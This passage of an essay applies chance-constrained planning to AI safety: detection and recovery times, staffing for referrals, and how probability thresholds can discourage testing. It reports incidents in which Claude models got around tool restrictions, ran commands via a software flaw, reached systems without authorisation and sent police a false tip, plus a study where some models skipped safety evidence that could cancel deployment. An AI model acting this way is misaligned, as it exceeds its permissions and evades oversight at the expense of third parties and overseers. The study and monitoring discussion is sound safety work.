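Hashimoto and colleagues devised these measures for water systems, and applying them to AI is an analogy rather than an established practice. For an AI system, the closest match to a bad period is the time from its first violation until someone has stopped it and repaired the damage. Resilience depends on how quickly people notice and respond, and vulnerability on how much harm the system can do before they do.

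Refusal is the simplest fallback, because it needs no person and takes effect before the harm. An agent's equivalent is to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Like load shedding, this gives up one task to protect everything else the model could reach. But stopping is safe only if the system is in a safe state at that moment. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave records missing from both the old and new copies, so the company should have it work in steps that someone can undo.

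Handing questions over to people requires spare staff. Suppose the medicine chatbot refers 1% of its 100,000 daily questions to pharmacists, who can each answer 80 a day. The company needs 13 pharmacists to handle these 1,000 referrals. If a drug recall triples the referrals for one day, the pharmacists will answer 1,040 and leave 1,960 people waiting. Clearing that backlog would take nearly two days even if no new questions came in. Average demand is therefore a poor basis for staffing. The company could size the team as the EU sizes grid reserves, to cover referrals on 99% of days and also the worst single event it can foresee.

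### A false tip that took 81 days to report

Detection is the weak point in several recent failures by AI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

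The sensitive form was a tip line for unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page and wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

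Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and took another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own report). The police, who had been unaware of the tip until then, called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

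By the reservoir measures, this failure had low severity and a very slow recovery. Anthropic deserves little credit for the low severity, because the police website marked the tip as spam, which kept it from investigators. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for 81 days nobody could have told them that it came from a machine. The system's reliability is unknown because the published accounts don't give the number of similar test runs.

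We can estimate the rate of violations in an earlier set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the evaluation partner's test environments to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. These runs would have satisfied a chance constraint with p = 0.9999, which allows about 14 violations in that many runs, but few people would find this reassuring when a violation is a break-in to a real company's systems.

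The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic found that case only after August, when it noticed the gap. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 working years, so large-scale detection has to rely on automatic graders, which have blind spots.

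### What faster detection is worth

The agent described earlier misreads its permissions and then breaks a rule in one action out of 100. At 10,000 actions a day, it will break the rule about four times if the company notices within an hour, and 8,100 times if the company takes 81 days.

Faster repair can also help a system satisfy its constraint. If the constraint limits the share of time that a system spends in a failed state, that share is

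D/(M + D)

where D is the average length of a failure and M is the average time from the end of one failure to the start of the next. With M = 1,000 days, failures of 81 days put the system in a failed state 7.5% of the time. Failures of one day reduce this to 0.1%, although new failures start slightly more often than before. A company that can't make its agent fail less often may therefore still be able to keep a promise about time, but not a promise about the number of incidents.

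Recovery times are hard to measure accurately because a company can time only the failures it finds. If it finds 90 violations within an hour and never finds another ten, its recorded average will be less than an hour. It can correct for this by planting violations, as firms do when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff. If it secretly inserted 100 forbidden actions into an agent's logs, and its monitors caught 90 within an hour, eight within a day and two not at all, it could estimate that about 2% of violations like the ones it planted go unnoticed.

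Since these incidents, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and has built tools that blocked all of the described cases in testing. That test is a sensible first check, but it is weak evidence of how often the tools would catch a new kind of violation, because their developers knew the cases in advance.

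## When a fixed probability threshold leads to bad decisions

A chance constraint can penalise a company for learning more, so the company can decide badly even if it meets the constraint, tests it properly and prepares for the violations it permits. Suppose the medicine company is about to release a new version of its chatbot. It estimates a 4% probability that the release will seriously harm someone, and its rule allows a release if that probability is at most 5%. A free test has a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 31% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%. The average estimate after the test is still 0.1 × 31% + 0.9 × 1% = 4%.

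Suppose a release is worth 100 to a company. If the probability threshold applies to what the company knows after the test, a bad result blocks the release.

| Policy | Chance of release | Average value | Overall risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 100% | 100 | 4% |
| Test, then apply the threshold | 90% | 90 | 0.9% |

Both policies satisfy the constraint, so a planner who maximises value chooses the first. The planner would give up as much as 10 in value to avoid a free test that cuts the risk of harm by more than three quarters.

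Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example in which free information has a negative value and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. The same can happen in the chatbot example. With a weaker test that showed an 80% risk one time in fifty and about 2.4% otherwise, the company would lose 2 from blocked releases. A perfect test, which revealed for certain whether harm would follow, would block 4% of releases, and the company would lose 4.

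This happens partly because the company's objective doesn't count avoided harm as a benefit. The threshold also removes the option of ignoring the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can't hurt a planner who works with a range of probabilities and is allowed to ignore it, but it can hurt one who has to act on it.

The penalty appears only when the initial risk is below the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, the company couldn't release the chatbot untested, but testing would allow it to release the chatbot nine times in ten. A threshold therefore encourages companies to test systems that look too risky and discourages them from testing those that look just safe enough.

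### The replies

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, complained in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau had only sketched the wider philosophical objections. Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that their critics had wrongly analysed a simple, artificial example and used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson said in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this point was tangential and left their conclusions unchanged.

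Other researchers asked whether using a chance constraint is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, under which free information never hurts. In *On the “Bayesability” of chance-constrained programming problems*, LaValle (1986) proved that, with finitely many options, no utility function reproduces the chance-constrained choices at every threshold if the best unconstrained plan can miss a constrained goal. The chatbot meets this condition because the most valuable plan is to release it every time. Jagannathan had used a utility function to derive well-behaved values of information, but LaValle objected in 1987 that this solved a different problem and so didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan replied the same year that LaValle's objection rested on an erroneously stated result. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, then used a numerical example from Jagannathan to illustrate how hard it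 is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model. Nau's note doesn't defend the method, though it is sometimes listed among the replies to Blau.

A better reply is to change what the probability covers. In 1972, Charnes and colleagues had already distinguished a "conditional" constraint, which uses the probability given what the planner has observed, from a "total" constraint, which covers the whole decision rule, judged before any observation. The chatbot rule above is conditional. Under a total constraint, the company may adopt the rule "test, and release whatever the result", because its overall risk is 4%. The rule's value is 100, the same as without the test, so testing no longer makes the company worse off.

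But this rule also permits a release when the company knows that the risk is 31%. With a total limit of 2%, the best rule is to release after all good results and after about 35% of bad results, chosen at random. Releases after good results use 0.9 percentage points of the limit, and releases after bad results use the other 1.1. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, count such random choices among the method's unattractive features.

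*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes the same behaviour in a cave-exploring robot. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks but offers a smaller reward. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. If a sensor reading raises the chance of rocks in A to 80%, the expected cost of entering it rises to 8. Under a limit set at the start, the best plan still enters A after this reading, because a good reading lowers the expected cost to 2 and the average over both readings is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Their constraint is on expected cost, but because the cost is either 10 or 0, a limit of 5 is equivalent to a 50% limit on the probability of damage.

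Their remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation. This keeps the robot out of A after a bad reading, but it brings back Blau's dilemma, because a robot that skipped the reading could always enter A. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, explain why later decisions depart from the original plan in this way. With a probability constraint on the final outcome, a planner can't continue the original plan knowing only the current physical state, such as the water level in a reservoir. The planner also has to track the probability distribution over states. This makes later decisions agree with the plan, but it doesn't make a 31% risk acceptable.

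### Which reading suits a safety rule

The total reading suits a routine whose good and bad cases average out for the same people, such as a rule for reservoir releases over many seasons. The conditional reading seems right for a decision to expose people to serious harm, because good test results in other cases don't help someone harmed after a bad one.

The conditional reading then needs a second rule so that whoever profits from the release doesn't decide whether to test. A regulator could require a list of affordable tests and apply the threshold to the results. The company could also include harm in its objective, as a penalty for a harmful release. In the example, the test is worth running if that penalty is above about 323. With a penalty of 2,000, releasing without the test is worth 100 − 0.04 × 2,000 = 20 on average, and testing first is worth 0.9 × (100 − 0.01 × 2,000) = 72.

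Safeguards for AI agents can have the same flaw. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a check that lets an agent act only if the expected loss and the probability of harm, given what the agent knows, are both within limits. The reference formula for this check also includes the option of looking for more information first. Suppose the chatbot's probabilities apply, harm causes a loss of slightly more than 1, and declining to act causes a loss of 1. Acting immediately then has an expected loss of about 0.04. Looking first has an expected loss of about 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, because the 5% limit forces the agent to decline after a bad result, so the formula ranks acting without looking as the better choice.

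Some evidence suggests that AI models avoid information when it threatens a deployment. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. When inspection was free and had no consequences, all four always inspected. When they had to act on any problems they found, which could delay or cancel the deployment, o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still always inspected. Without the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. This test used only 50 scenarios, some chosen because models had previously skipped inspection. In the larger benchmark, every model except o3 still inspected nearly always when warned of mandatory review and possible cancellation, so the effect depends on the model and the setting.

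### Risks just above and below the line

A 5% threshold accepts a plan with a 4.9% risk and rejects one with a 5.1% risk, even if the second is worth 1,000 times as much. These two risks are also hard to tell apart by measurement, because for a violation rate near 5%, even 10,000 graded answers leave a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way.

Every yes-or-no rule, including one based on expected loss, has a point at which the answer changes. Under an expected-loss rule, the two options are worth nearly the same near that point, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. With a probability threshold, a tiny error in the risk estimate can lead to a loss of 999.

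Regulators make the cutoff less abrupt by using bands of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the usual principle is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. A safety margin helps with measurement error, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies often leave it out.

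A fixed threshold does have the advantage that an inspector can check a 5% limit without knowing what the release is worth to the company. The company also can't argue that the release is valuable enough to be an exception.

### When no plan meets the threshold

A threshold can also rule out every available plan. In the two-reservoir study described earlier, no fixed schedule kept all the limits with a probability above 95%, and a reservoir operator can't remove the risk by stopping the rain. The chatbot company always has a plan that keeps any limit on harm caused by the release, because it can decline to release.

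When no plan meets the threshold, one option is to choose the plan with the highest probability of keeping the limits, an objective that Charnes and Cooper studied in 1963. They connected it with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. Maximising this probability can be expensive, as it was for the two reservoirs. The operator could limit the loss by setting a minimum profit and then maximising the probability among the plans that achieve it. The operator should still report that the chosen plan misses the threshold, because lowering p until some plan passes would hide the shortfall.

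### When risk below the threshold counts as free

Bordley and Pollock compare two designs. One meets all its safety limits with exactly the required probability, and the other costs a penny more and always meets them. A planner who minimises cost under a chance constraint will always choose the cheaper one. They point out that under modern product liability law, someone injured by that design could sue the company for not spending the extra penny.

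The same problem affects the paper's example of a beam that should be as light as possible without bending too far. The chance constraint selects the same width whatever the material's density. If the beam is part of an aircraft wing, extra width burns less extra fuel when the material is lighter, so the designer should probably make the beam wider for safety, but the constraint gives no reason to do so.

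The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable deals with much of this objection. A planner can build it in by charging for violations below the limit as well:

maximise value − c · P(violation), subject to P(violation) ≤ ε

With any reasonable price c, the planner spends the penny. The limit still applies if c turns out to be too low.

### Thresholds, penalties and expected utility

If a planner can price violations, the limit may be unnecessary. A recourse model includes the cost of whatever the planner does after the uncertain quantity is known. Suppose it costs the oil supplier $5 to hold a barrel through the winter, and emergency oil costs an extra $100 a barrel. The supplier should add stock until the cost of one more barrel equals the emergency cost it is expected to save:

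5 = 100 × P(demand exceeds stock)

The best probability of a shortage is therefore 5%, which requires a stock of 116,400 barrels. A chance constraint with p = 0.95 gives the same plan. Symonds (1968), in *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems*, showed that many inventory and scheduling problems have chance-constrained equivalents of this kind.

Two models that give the same answer now can give different answers when costs change. If the extra cost of emergency oil rises to $500 a barrel, the recourse model lowers the shortage probability to 1% and raises the stock to 123,300 barrels, while a supplier who keeps p at 0.95 holds the same stock as before. Hogan and colleagues' main complaint was similar. They argued that converting a recourse model to a chance constraint loses much of what makes it useful, even when the two are mathematically equivalent.

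A fixed penalty per violation is simpler than a recourse model, but it penalises a one-barrel shortage as much as a disastrous one. Expected utility can account for severity and attitudes to risk, if someone can supply the utility function. Bordley and Pollock think few engineers can, so they propose maximising the probability that a design meets both its safety limits and an uncertain performance target. This avoids Blau's dilemma and needs no p, but it needs a distribution for the target. It also treats missing the target and breaking a safety limit as equally bad, which may suit a machine part but not a chatbot that could recommend a fatal dose.

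Some harms have no agreed price. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis handles high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms poorly, and they cite discrimination and human rights violations as hard to estimate. For such harms, a threshold is often the better choice, especially if plausible prices lead to opposite decisions or the company doing the calculation would profit from assigning the harm a low price.

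A threshold that allows some risk of harm does not treat the harm as infinitely bad, because an infinitely bad harm would rule out every plan with any chance of violation. If a benefit of 100 only just justifies a 5% risk, the harm is equivalent to a loss of 100/0.05 = 2,000. The case for a threshold is that people can agree on a limit, and enforce it, without first agreeing on how bad the harm is.

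### Choosing p from a cost curve

A planner can choose p less arbitrarily by comparing the cost of the cheapest plan at several values of ε. The figures below are for the oil supplier, with normally distributed demand and a holding cost of $5 a barrel.

| ε | Stock (barrels) | Extra cost per winter | Shortages avoided per 1,000 winters | Cost per shortage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 116,400 | | | |
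| 1% | 123,300 | $34,500 | 40 | about $860,000 |
| 0.1% | 130,900 | $38,000 | 9 | about $4.2 million |
| 0.01% | 137,200 | $31,500 | 0.9 | about $35 million |

Each row shows the change from the row above. The extra cost per winter hardly changes, but it prevents far fewer shortages each time. If a shortage does about $2 million of damage, the supplier should tighten the limit to 1% but stop well before 0.1%. If nobody can put a dollar figure on a shortage, the table still helps, because a question such as whether avoiding one is worth $4 million is more concrete than a question about p.

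The shape of the curve differs between systems. On the 24-bus grid described earlier, reducing the joint ε from 10% to 1% raised generation cost by only about 1%, so the lower ε is easy to justify. Any such curve is less reliable at very small ε, where it depends on the tail of the distribution.

### Who should choose when others bear the risk

The medicine company pays for extra pharmacists, while its customers suffer the harm from bad answers. If the company both draws the cost curve and chooses the point on it, it will probably accept more risk than its customers would. Aviation separates these two jobs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at one in a billion per flight hour.

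AI companies mostly set their own limits, often vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on risk tolerance because the developer relied on terms such as "acceptable" without defining them. It recommends stating the maximum risk as a probability and a severity. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw users and the public as broadly vulnerable but placed most of the responsibility on developers and governance bodies. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

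The people at risk may want a much stricter limit than developers do. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians surveyed expect AI to meet aviation safety standards. But that expectation isn't enough to set p, because it doesn't show what people would give up for that level of safety. For the medicine chatbot, a panel of patients, pharmacists and regulators could see the company's cost curve, have it independently checked, and choose the limit before the company knows whether its chatbot would pass.
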